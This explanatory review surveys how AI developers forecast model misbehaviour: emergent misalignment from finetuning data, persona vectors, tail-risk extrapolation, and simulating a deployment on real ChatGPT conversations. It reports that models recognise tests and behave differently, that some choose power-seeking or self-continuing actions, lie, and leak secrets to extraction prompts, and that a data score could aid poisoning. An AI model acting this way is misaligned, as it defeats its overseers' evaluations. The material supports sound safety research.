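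Ye and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made the company's model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which Anthropic found only after release.

### Many policies fit the same data

A training set specifies what a model should output only for the inputs in the set. Many policies would produce those outputs but respond differently to other inputs. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence is compatible with more than one hypothesis, so choosing between them requires something beyond the evidence.

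Bayes' rule shows how this applies to insecure code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns a probability to each of three kinds of assistant, then sees five examples of the assistant writing insecure code that nobody asked for.

| Kind of assistant | Probability before | Chance of writing such code each time | Probability after five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
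| Careless | 0.015 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Malicious | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The examples nearly rule out the honest assistant, but they don't help distinguish the careless one from the malicious one, because both would write this code equally often. The ratio between those two is three to one both before and after training, and would be the same after 6,000 examples. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three assistants would have supplied it, so the first column would hardly have changed. This fits the result of the educational control.

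The table leaves out a fourth policy, an assistant that writes insecure code and is otherwise unchanged. It fits the data perfectly. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that training reaches broad misalignment more easily than this narrow version. If so, which policy the model learns depends partly on how easily training can get from the starting weights to each of them.

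The starting weights come from pre-training, so a forecaster with the whole training record and unlimited computing power could in theory account for them. In practice, the forecaster usually has only a finetuning set and a finished model. Ye and colleagues tested how much the choice of model matters. They had used one small model to find datasets with side effects, and they then finetuned five other models on each dataset. In 72 per cent of cases the side effect appeared in all five, which means much of the information is in the data. The side effects that were hardest to foresee from the text also depended most on the model. The share was 84 per cent for datasets whose effect every automated reviewer had guessed, and 53 per cent for those whose effect none had guessed.

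### Characters learned from text

The persona selection hypothesis, proposed by Marks and colleagues, is that training selects among characters the model learned in pre-training. To forecast the effect of a training example, one asks what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, and expects the assistant to become more like that character. People who put security holes in code without saying so are more often malicious than people who don't, so the hypothesis predicts that training on such code will make the assistant more malicious. It also predicts that training on archaic bird names will make the assistant more like someone from the nineteenth century, since people who use those names are more often from that period.

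The hypothesis makes predictions that developers can use. One is that the prompt can change what a model learns from the same answer. If the prompt asks for insecure code, providing it suggests an obedient assistant rather than a malicious one, and finetuning on such examples no longer produces broad misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which this method, inoculation prompting, cut the misalignment of a small GPT-4.1 model from about 20 per cent to about 3 per cent, although suitable prompts could bring much of it back. Another prediction is that training an assistant to claim it has no hidden instructions should make it more willing to lie in general, whereas training it to decline to reveal them should not.

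Descriptions of a character should shape a model's behaviour as well as examples of that behaviour, and sometimes they do. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no German answers in that training. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding more accounts of badly behaved AI systems to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse.

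Some evidence also comes from inside the models. Wang and colleagues (2025) found an activation pattern in GPT-4o that grew stronger with emergent misalignment. Misaligned answers increased when they strengthened the pattern and decreased when they suppressed it. In ordinary text, the same pattern was active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

Marks and colleagues describe cases that fit this account less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered that it does not, then corrected itself. Strings of near-gibberish can also make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, and it is hard to imagine a character they would persuade. Marks and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model is imitating the assistant badly, much as an author can write a character badly. That may be right, but if any unexpected behaviour can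 be attributed to bad imitation, the account is difficult to refute.

Subliminal learning is a harder case. Nothing about "845, 778, 982" suggests a cat lover to a human reader. A defender could reply that the numbers are slightly more probable, for that particular model, when it is imitating a cat lover. One of the methods that Ye and colleagues tried relies on such differences. It keeps the training examples with the highest values of

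$$\log p(y \mid \text{instruction}, x) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and the instruction describes the trait. The reply may save the hypothesis, but it gives up its main convenience, which was that a person could read the data and ask who would write it.

Li and colleagues dispute the character account. They finetuned several models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, then measured how harmful their answers were on hundreds of real user prompts. The answers were most harmful on prompts that resembled the training data. For comparison, they also induced bad behavior by instructing models to be evil or by putting eight examples of evil answers in the prompt. On four models finetuned on insecure code, the correlation between harmfulness and distance from the training data averaged −0.75. It averaged −0.08 with the evil instruction and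 +0.43 with the examples, so finetuning did not simply give the models a generally evil character.

However, these averages combine very different results from different models. With the evil instruction, the correlation ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another, and in the first model it was about the same as after finetuning. A character can also behave differently in different settings. The results count against the idea of a single evil persona that appears everywhere, but less strongly against the weaker claim that finetuning makes certain characters more likely, especially in contexts like the training examples.

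They also changed the format of datasets while keeping the content, for example by turning medical advice into computer code that returns the advice. Misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average. A forecaster who asked what sort of person would give the advice would not have predicted so large a drop.

### Measuring the pull of the data

Influence functions are the classical method for connecting a model's behaviour to individual training examples. Suppose training has found weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss, and let $f$ be some measurable behaviour, such as the log probability of a hostile answer. If the developer gives one example $z$ a slightly larger weight $\epsilon$ in training, the best weights shift a little, and the behaviour changes by about

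$$\Delta f \approx -\epsilon\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

$L$ is the loss on the example, $\nabla$ stands for the derivatives with respect to the weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. An example has a large influence if making it more probable moves the weights in a direction that changes $f$.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, $H$ would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also applies only to small changes around an existing model, so it is better suited to tracing a behaviour back to its sources than to forecasting one. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the method to large language models, and *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) uses attribution of this general kind to study emergent misalignment.

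With a cruder version, a developer can calculate before finetuning how one training step on each example would change $f$, using only the two sets of first derivatives. Ye and colleagues used a similar score to reward a model for writing training examples that would produce a chosen side effect. The same calculation could help someone screen data or poison it, but either use requires them to decide first which behaviour $f$ measures.

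Persona vectors represent traits rather than individual examples. Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced them in *Persona Vectors* (2025). To get a vector for "evil", a researcher records a model's activations under instructions to be evil and under instructions to be kind, averages each set, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is a direction in activation space. Steering the model along this direction strengthens or weakens the trait, and finetuning that changes the trait also shifts the activations along it.

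This suggests a check on a dataset before training. The researcher runs the starting model on each training answer $y_i$ and on the answer $\hat y_i$ that the model would have given itself, and averages the difference along the vector:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a(x_i,y_i) - a(x_i,\hat y_i)\big)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $a$ stands for the activations. A high score means that the data would pull the model towards the trait. The check can only cover traits for which somebody has made a vector, and it assumes that the trait corresponds to the same direction whatever the data.

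Li and colleagues found that misalignment directions taken from finetuned models can differ greatly between datasets, although other researchers had thought they were nearly the same. In the Olmo model, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3 per cent.

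Their own predictor, which needs no trait vector, measures how far each test prompt's activations in the starting model lie from the average over the training prompts. After finetuning, prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with close to zero before finetuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before finetuning could predict alignment scores on individual questions afterwards.

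The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates how closely the distance tracks the model's behavior. Li and colleagues grouped the prompts into bins of up to 20 and correlated the averages, which removes much of the noise, and they reported the layer that gave the best result. The distance can rank prompts by how badly the finetuned model will answer them, but it does not give the overall rate of bad answers. It also failed when they changed a prompt without changing its meaning, for instance by adding a random token at the end.

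*From Data to Behavior* (2026) tries to forecast the rate itself. It averages the activations that the candidate data produces and adds them to the starting model's activations while the model answers test questions. On a task involving pandas, the method forecast 23.2 per cent for a model whose rate after finetuning was 63.4 per cent. The forecast was far too low, but it got the direction right, while searching the data for keywords gave a forecast of zero. For another model, the method took about 450 seconds of computing time, compared with 2,500 for finetuning.

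### Forecasts made before training

Chen, Lee and colleagues ran the broadest test so far in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026). They assembled over 5,000 questions about whether finetuning a particular model on a particular dataset would make a particular kind of failure noticeably more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, including flattery and deception. They settled each forecasting question by giving the model 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option, before and after finetuning. An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than harmless finetuning would cause. The final test used the five strongest models and datasets that the forecasters had not trained on.

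Leading language models did poorly when they only read a sample of the data and gave a probability that the failure would appear. They scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5. The score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the chance that a case in which the failure appeared gets a higher probability than a case in which it did not.

Chen and colleagues did better, scoring 0.80, by splitting up the problem. A language model searches the dataset for bad patterns and writes a report. A second step uses the report to score how consistently the data pushes towards the failure in question. The highest such score across all 16 failures is taken as a measure of how broadly the data corrupts the model. A simple statistical model then combines these two numbers with how often that failure appeared in earlier experiments and how often the starting model already picks the misaligned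 option.

Most of its success came from the measure of broad corruption, which had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failures that appeared. This agrees with the finding that training on narrow data often leads to broad misalignment. The training dataset also mattered more than the model or the particular failure, so reading the data is worthwhile even though it can't predict the outcome with certainty.

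The probabilities were only modestly useful. Chen and colleagues also report an average squared difference between forecast and outcome of 0.134, where lower is better. Failures appeared in about 22 per cent of the test cases, so always forecasting 22 per cent would have scored about 0.17.

They then used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from UltraChat, a real collection of training conversations. On the multiple-choice questions, models trained on the cleaned data were less misaligned than models trained on the full set. In longer, open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the difference was within the margin of error. A forecast of multiple-choice answers may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in conversation. The experiments also cover only finetuning on sets of 1,000 examples, not the reward-based training that shapes much of a current assistant's behaviour.

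The system still needs a list of failures to check for. Chen and colleagues propose using the measure of broad corruption to flag a dataset as risky without naming the failure. They suggest testing this by withholding some kinds of failure while training the forecaster, but they have not yet tried it.

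## Extrapolating from tests to rare cases and new conditions

Once a model exists, developers can test it directly instead of inferring its behaviour from smaller models or training data. But a test covers perhaps a few thousand queries, and developers use it to predict how the model will handle the millions or billions that follow. Those later queries may be of the same kind as the ones tested or of a different kind, such as the same problems in another language. The two predictions need different assumptions, and a test can be good evidence for one and poor evidence for the other.

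### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 queries at random from the traffic a model will receive, gets one answer to each and finds no failures. If the model fails on a share $p$ of queries, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For $n$ queries,

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

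If a test of 1,000 queries finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. A model that fails at this rate would fail about 30,000 times in 10 million queries, yet about one in 20 such tests would find no failures. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million queries without a failure.

The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, so 1,000 rewordings of 20 questions would support a much weaker conclusion. The limit applies only to the whole mixture of queries. If 10 of the 1,000 queries came from teenagers, the limit for teenagers alone would be 26 per cent. A model that recognised teenagers and answered them differently could fail on a quarter of their queries and still have a 6 per cent chance of passing all 10.

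### Measuring each query more closely

A model samples its words at random, so a query that got a harmless answer may get a harmful one on the next try. The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that the model responds to it with a specified behaviour. It gives a tester more information than a single pass or fail, because it can show that one query with a harmless answer was much more likely than another to produce a harmful one.

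*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 313 requests that an assistant should refuse. When the models always chose the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. Across 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests and Qwen to 64 per cent. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

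An automated judge classified the answers, and there were so many that even rare errors could affect the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would cause 63 per cent of the requests to be flagged. The figure for Olmo was lower, so the judge was probably more accurate than this, at least on that model's answers.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every query is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They steered a copy of the model towards harmful answers, drew answers $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ from the copy, and weighted each by how probable it was in the original model compared with the copy:

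$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{steered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as probable in the steered copy as in the original counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They found that innocent rewordings of a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a measurement on one wording is a poor guide to how the model handles the topic.

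### Extending the line to rarer queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one among many more queries. They start by estimating the probability $p_i$ for each test query. In most of their experiments they calculated how probable one particular wording of the unwanted answer was, which is much cheaper than drawing thousands of answers but misses other wordings. They then convert each probability into a score:

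$$\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$$

A higher probability gives a higher score, and the scores can take any value, whereas probabilities are squeezed between 0 and 1. Next they rank the queries by score and work out the share $S(\psi)$ of queries that score above each value. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls roughly in a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$, which is negative, and $b$ to the ten highest scores. To find the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, they set $S$ to $1/n$ and solve for it, then convert the score back into a probability:

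$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a} \qquad\qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

Here is an invented example with a test of 1,000 queries, for which the fit gives $a = -2.10$ and $b = -10.11$:

| How rare the query is | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.000001 | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.53 | 0.01 | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.43 | 0.22 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.67 | 0.60 | forecast |

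A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failure. Yet the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce a failure more than half the time.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. One of them, the Gumbel family, has an upper tail of this shape. A model's scores need not belong to this family. Jones and colleagues use an analogy with scaling laws to argue that they do, then check the forecasts against data.

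The researchers tested two broad kinds of behaviour: giving harmful information that the model should withhold, and choosing, in multiple-choice questions, actions that would give an AI system more power or keep it running. The tests had between 100 and 1,000 queries, and the forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many. For comparison, the researchers also made forecasts by fitting a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

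On harmful information, forecasts of the highest elicitation probability missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the simpler method. Since 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by much more. Forecasts based on larger tests were more accurate. According to Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, 86 per cent of forecasts extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten.

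The method had a larger advantage in forecasting how many queries would exceed a chosen elicitation probability. Its average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude, against 3.7 for the simpler method. On the multiple-choice questions, its forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But when no test query had reached a probability of 0.5, its average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18. Developers most need a forecast in these cases, because they have not yet seen the model choose the unwanted action in testing.

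Many small risks can also add up. If a model gives one answer to each of $n$ queries, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a behaviour, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent, although no single query looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined probability, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

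### When the line is wrong

Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. In their experiments, they made this true by splitting one pool of machine-written queries into test queries and later queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on user messages to ChatGPT marked as toxic in a public collection. They forecast the highest probability that any message would make a model begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 messages was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for another 2,050, even though the second set was only about eight times as large and came from the same collection.

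The forecast works only if the line stays straight as far as the developer extends it and the test includes the kinds of query that will later score highest. A random sample can easily miss a rare kind. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum told a model to keep a password secret and gave it prompts designed to extract it. The most effective kind made up 0.32 per cent of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while the later set of 891 usually contained at least one, so the fitted line described only the weaker prompts. When the researchers took the test prompts only from the mildest kind, the average squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

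Chance can also make the forecast too high, and Schwarzer and Niekum show that the standard way of estimating how rare the top ten scores are tends to do this. This fits the earlier result of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were too low only 34 per cent of the time. A developer still can't count on the forecast to overstate the risk, because one kind of query missing from the tests can outweigh the usual overestimate.

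As a remedy, Schwarzer and Niekum finetune the model until its highest scores follow the line. This cut the squared error about 60-fold in the password experiment, and a gentler version cut it 3.2-fold on the toxic messages. They warn that such training could lower the measured risk without making the model safer, for example if the model leaked the password later in its answer. They found no such leaks in the models they checked.

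Another way to find rare behaviour is to search in stages while tracking its probability. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with randomly generated prompts and keep a fixed share of them, those that produce the most extreme answers. They then generate variations on those prompts, keep the variations whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeat. If they keep a tenth in each of two rounds and 30 of the last 100 prompts cross the chosen threshold, the estimated probability is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.003$.

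Eshra and colleagues used this method to measure the probability of excessively long answers in 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. However, the prompts are strings of tokens that a program builds from random numbers and another model's vocabulary, and replacing that other model changed the probabilities substantially. The researchers therefore offer their figures for comparing models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

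### Predicting scores in an untested language

A forecaster predicting how well a model will handle a new kind of query needs to know how it differs from the kinds already tested and which differences affect performance. Languages are convenient for studying this because researchers can pose the same problem in each one.

Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, took 100 problems derived from the GSM8K school mathematics test and turned them into templates with changeable names and numbers. Native speakers, helped by language models, translated the templates so that the set covered 15 languages. The researchers filled in each template 20 times, which gave 30,000 problems. They then modelled the probability $\pi$ that a given model solves a given problem:

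$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = x^{\top}\beta + u_{\text{model}} + u_{\text{language}} + u_{\text{model, language}} + \ldots$$

The features $x$ include the model's size, whether it reasons at length before answering, how much web text exists in the language, and how much the language's grammar differs from that of English. The $u$ terms adjust for whatever the features don't explain. By this formula, a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English.

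To test the formula, Enevoldsen and colleagues left out one language at a time, refitted the formula on the other 14 and predicted results for the missing one. Their predictions were off by an average of 3.2 percentage points for a language's average difficulty and 5.98 points for a particular model's score in that language. These errors were 63 and 39 per cent smaller, respectively, than those from guessing the average.

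The features explained 92 per cent of the variance between languages but only 23 per cent of the model-by-language variance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model scores 5 points lower in Marathi than in English and another scores 35 points lower. The average drop of 20 points is a difference between languages, and each model's 15-point departure from that average is a model-by-language difference. The features can predict the average drop well, but not which model will drop more.

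In the most striking case, Apertus-70B scored 23 per cent in English, where the formula predicted 75. English has the most web text of any language in the study, and the researchers measured grammatical distance from it, so a forecaster would have had little reason to expect trouble. The test counts an answer in the wrong format as wrong, so it's unclear from the score alone whether the model failed at the mathematics or at following the instructions.

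Even changing the names and numbers in the problems lowered scores by 3.14 points on average. The drop ranged from 1.7 points in English to 5.5 in Russian, and neither the amount of web text in a language nor its grammar predicted the size of the drop. The study covers only school mathematics, and Enevoldsen and colleagues caution that language may affect other subjects differently.

### Comparing what a task demands with what a model can do

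Most tasks have no ready-made list of features like the amount of web text in a language. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides one, with instructions for rating any question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it contains. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might get a 4 for understanding minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

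A language model applied these instructions to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 models and plotted each model's success rate against the demand level on each scale. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the forecast is that the model will fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is 2.

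For numerical forecasts, they trained a simple statistical predictor for each model. Its input was the 18 ratings and an estimate of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with a language model finetuned to predict success from the question text, and with a predictor that used only the average meaning of the question's words. The scores below measure how well each predictor ranks the questions a model got right above those it got wrong, where random guessing would score 0.5.

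| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Finetuned language model | Average word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings did no better than the finetuned model. They became more useful as the questions became less familiar, presumably because a rating for logical reasoning means much the same in any benchmark, while a pattern in the wording may not. A benchmark's average score gives every question the same forecast, so it could not have distinguished between questions.

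Accuracy on new benchmarks fell most for models that reason at length. The score for OpenAI's o1 dropped from 0.85 to 0.71, while the score for GPT-4o dropped from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues point to combinations of demands that their questions didn't cover, and to a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models to fail. Models have become much stronger since, so anyone using the scales now would need even harder questions.

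### What justifies each inference

A developer can apply a measured failure rate to later queries of the same kind if the test queries were a random sample of them. To estimate the rate of failures rarer than about $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of test queries, the developer must also assume how the trend in the highest scores continues beyond the test data. They can partly check this assumption by fitting a line to the highest scores in a small part of the data and using it to predict the rest, but this can't show whether the trend holds beyond the full data set.

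A prediction for a new kind of query depends on whether past differences between kinds of query also hold for the new one, and on whether this model is an exception. The most direct check is to run a small test under the new conditions. When Enevoldsen and colleagues added results from ten templates in the missing language, the average error for a particular model fell from 5.98 points to 4.19.

When failures are rare, it is not enough for test queries to be broadly similar to later ones. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the number of queries is large enough. Suppose one in a million later queries is of a new kind that the model always gets wrong. This would hardly change any average, but 10 million queries would produce roughly ten failures. Replaying real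 conversations can make a test more like actual use, but only for situations that past users have created.

Tests can't rule out a behaviour that depends on a condition they leave out, however many times the model passes. For example, a model that can detect when it is being tested might show the behaviour only when there is no sign of a test.

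## Rehearsing a release on real conversations

A laboratory's test prompts usually differ from the messages its users send, because testers look for prompts that are likely to cause trouble. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set, for example, consists of real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 5.7 per cent of its answers to the prompts about hate in this set. The rate among its replies to ChatGPT users was 0.039 per cent, according to Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

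The failure rate in tests doesn't always rise and fall with the rate in real use. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, failures on the test prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1 to 2.9 per cent, while in real use they fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies. If the two rates did move together, the test rate would still be useful despite being about 150 times too high.

Tests can also mislead because a model may recognise them and behave differently. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI deal with both problems by testing an unreleased model on conversations that real people have already had.

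### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its answer, so *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it.

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognizes a test is to ask it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, with questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at ranking tests above real conversations, where guessing gives 0.5, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. These figures are closer to an upper limit, because a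 model that can tell the difference when asked may never think about it otherwise. The method also relies on the model answering honestly.

Another way is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer, and count how often it mentions being tested. This gives a lower limit on how often the model recognises a test, since it can recognise one without mentioning it.

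Researchers can also look for the distinction in a model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six openly available models and found in each a layer whose activations separated test prompts from ordinary chats with a score above 0.7. Yet only 0.17 to 6.1 per cent of the models' answers expressed any awareness of being tested, and the prompts whose activations looked most test-like were hardly more likely to produce such answers. The ordinary chats came from one collection and the test prompts from another, so the separation may partly reflect differences in subject or style.

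How often models mention being tested depends heavily on the test. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, and Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite both figures. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reports a rise from 2 to 20.6 per cent between early and late checkpoints of one reward-based training run. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found a rate of 16 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, compared with 43 per cent for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. On tasks that were not designed to catch a model misbehaving, 11 of 15 models had rates below 5 per cent in every condition, according to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026).

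A drop in how often a model mentions tests doesn't necessarily mean it recognizes fewer of them. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model mentioned tests less than its predecessor did, although further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. Hobbhahn reports that covert misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added to it, which suggests that some models behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic saw signs of awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 but only modest effects on its behaviour. Awareness can also make behaviour worse, because a model that takes a situation to be simulated may treat harmful actions as harmless.

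### The five steps of deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to plan a trip and then asked what the train tickets would cost. The researchers keep the conversation through that second question and replace GPT-5.2's answer with one from GPT-5.4. A grader then checks, among other things, whether GPT-5.4 claims to have looked up prices when it hasn't.

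For a candidate model $X$ and a model $Y$ that is already in use, the full procedure is as follows.

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with $Y$ and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. $X$ writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
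4. The developer adds any new kinds to the list, fixes the grading instructions for each kind, and has a language model grade the replies. The share of replies that show behaviour $c$, written $r_c(X \to Y)$, is the forecast of $r_c(X)$, the rate after release.
5. If the developer releases $X$, the same grader goes through real conversations with $X$, and the developer compares the two rates.

The overall rate of a behaviour depends on how common each type of request is. A laboratory with an ordinary test suite has to guess these proportions, but a replay takes them from a sample of real conversations, at least for the recent past. If one conversation in 50 comes from a worried teenager, about one in 50 replayed conversations will too, with the teenager's own spelling and worries, so the tester doesn't have to imitate one.

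### The trial on four releases

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. Eleven involved writing or encouraging things OpenAI forbids, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to be working on something in the background.

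The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. People may discuss their most sensitive matters in some of these excluded conversations, so the measured rates apply only to the remaining traffic, not to everything GPT-5.4 does.

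For the first three models, the researchers worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April. This was after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so the researchers could not have fitted the revised forecasts to the results.

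They compared the forecasts with two baselines. The previous-rate baseline assumes that each behaviour will be as common in the new model as it was in the last one. The other uses the Challenging Prompts. For each kind of forbidden content, the researchers fitted a line relating the logarithm of earlier models' failure rates on those prompts to the logarithm of their rates in real use, then used it to forecast GPT-5.4's rate from its test result. They had only three earlier models for each line, and such prompts existed for nine of the 20 behaviours.

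To describe how far off a forecast is, they divide the larger of the two rates by the smaller:

$$\text{error factor} = \max\left(\frac{r_{\text{forecast}}}{r_{\text{real}}},\ \frac{r_{\text{real}}}{r_{\text{forecast}}}\right)$$

A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 when the real rate is 15 has an error factor of 1.5, and so does a forecast of 15 when the real rate is 10. The rate for $K$ cases in $N$ replies is calculated as $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$ to avoid dividing by zero when no cases are found.

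### Large changes and small ones

The simulation succeeded most clearly at forecasting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. The researchers replayed conversations with both the old model and the new one and compared the results. Among kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the Challenging Prompts.

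Three of the six misses for the Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not show a change in either direction. The simulation missed once, when it forecast that forbidden sexual content would fall from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. The real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

When the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 8 of 14 cases, and the Challenging Prompts did so in 9. A developer doesn't know in advance which changes will be large, so 12 in 13 overstates how often a forecast would be right.

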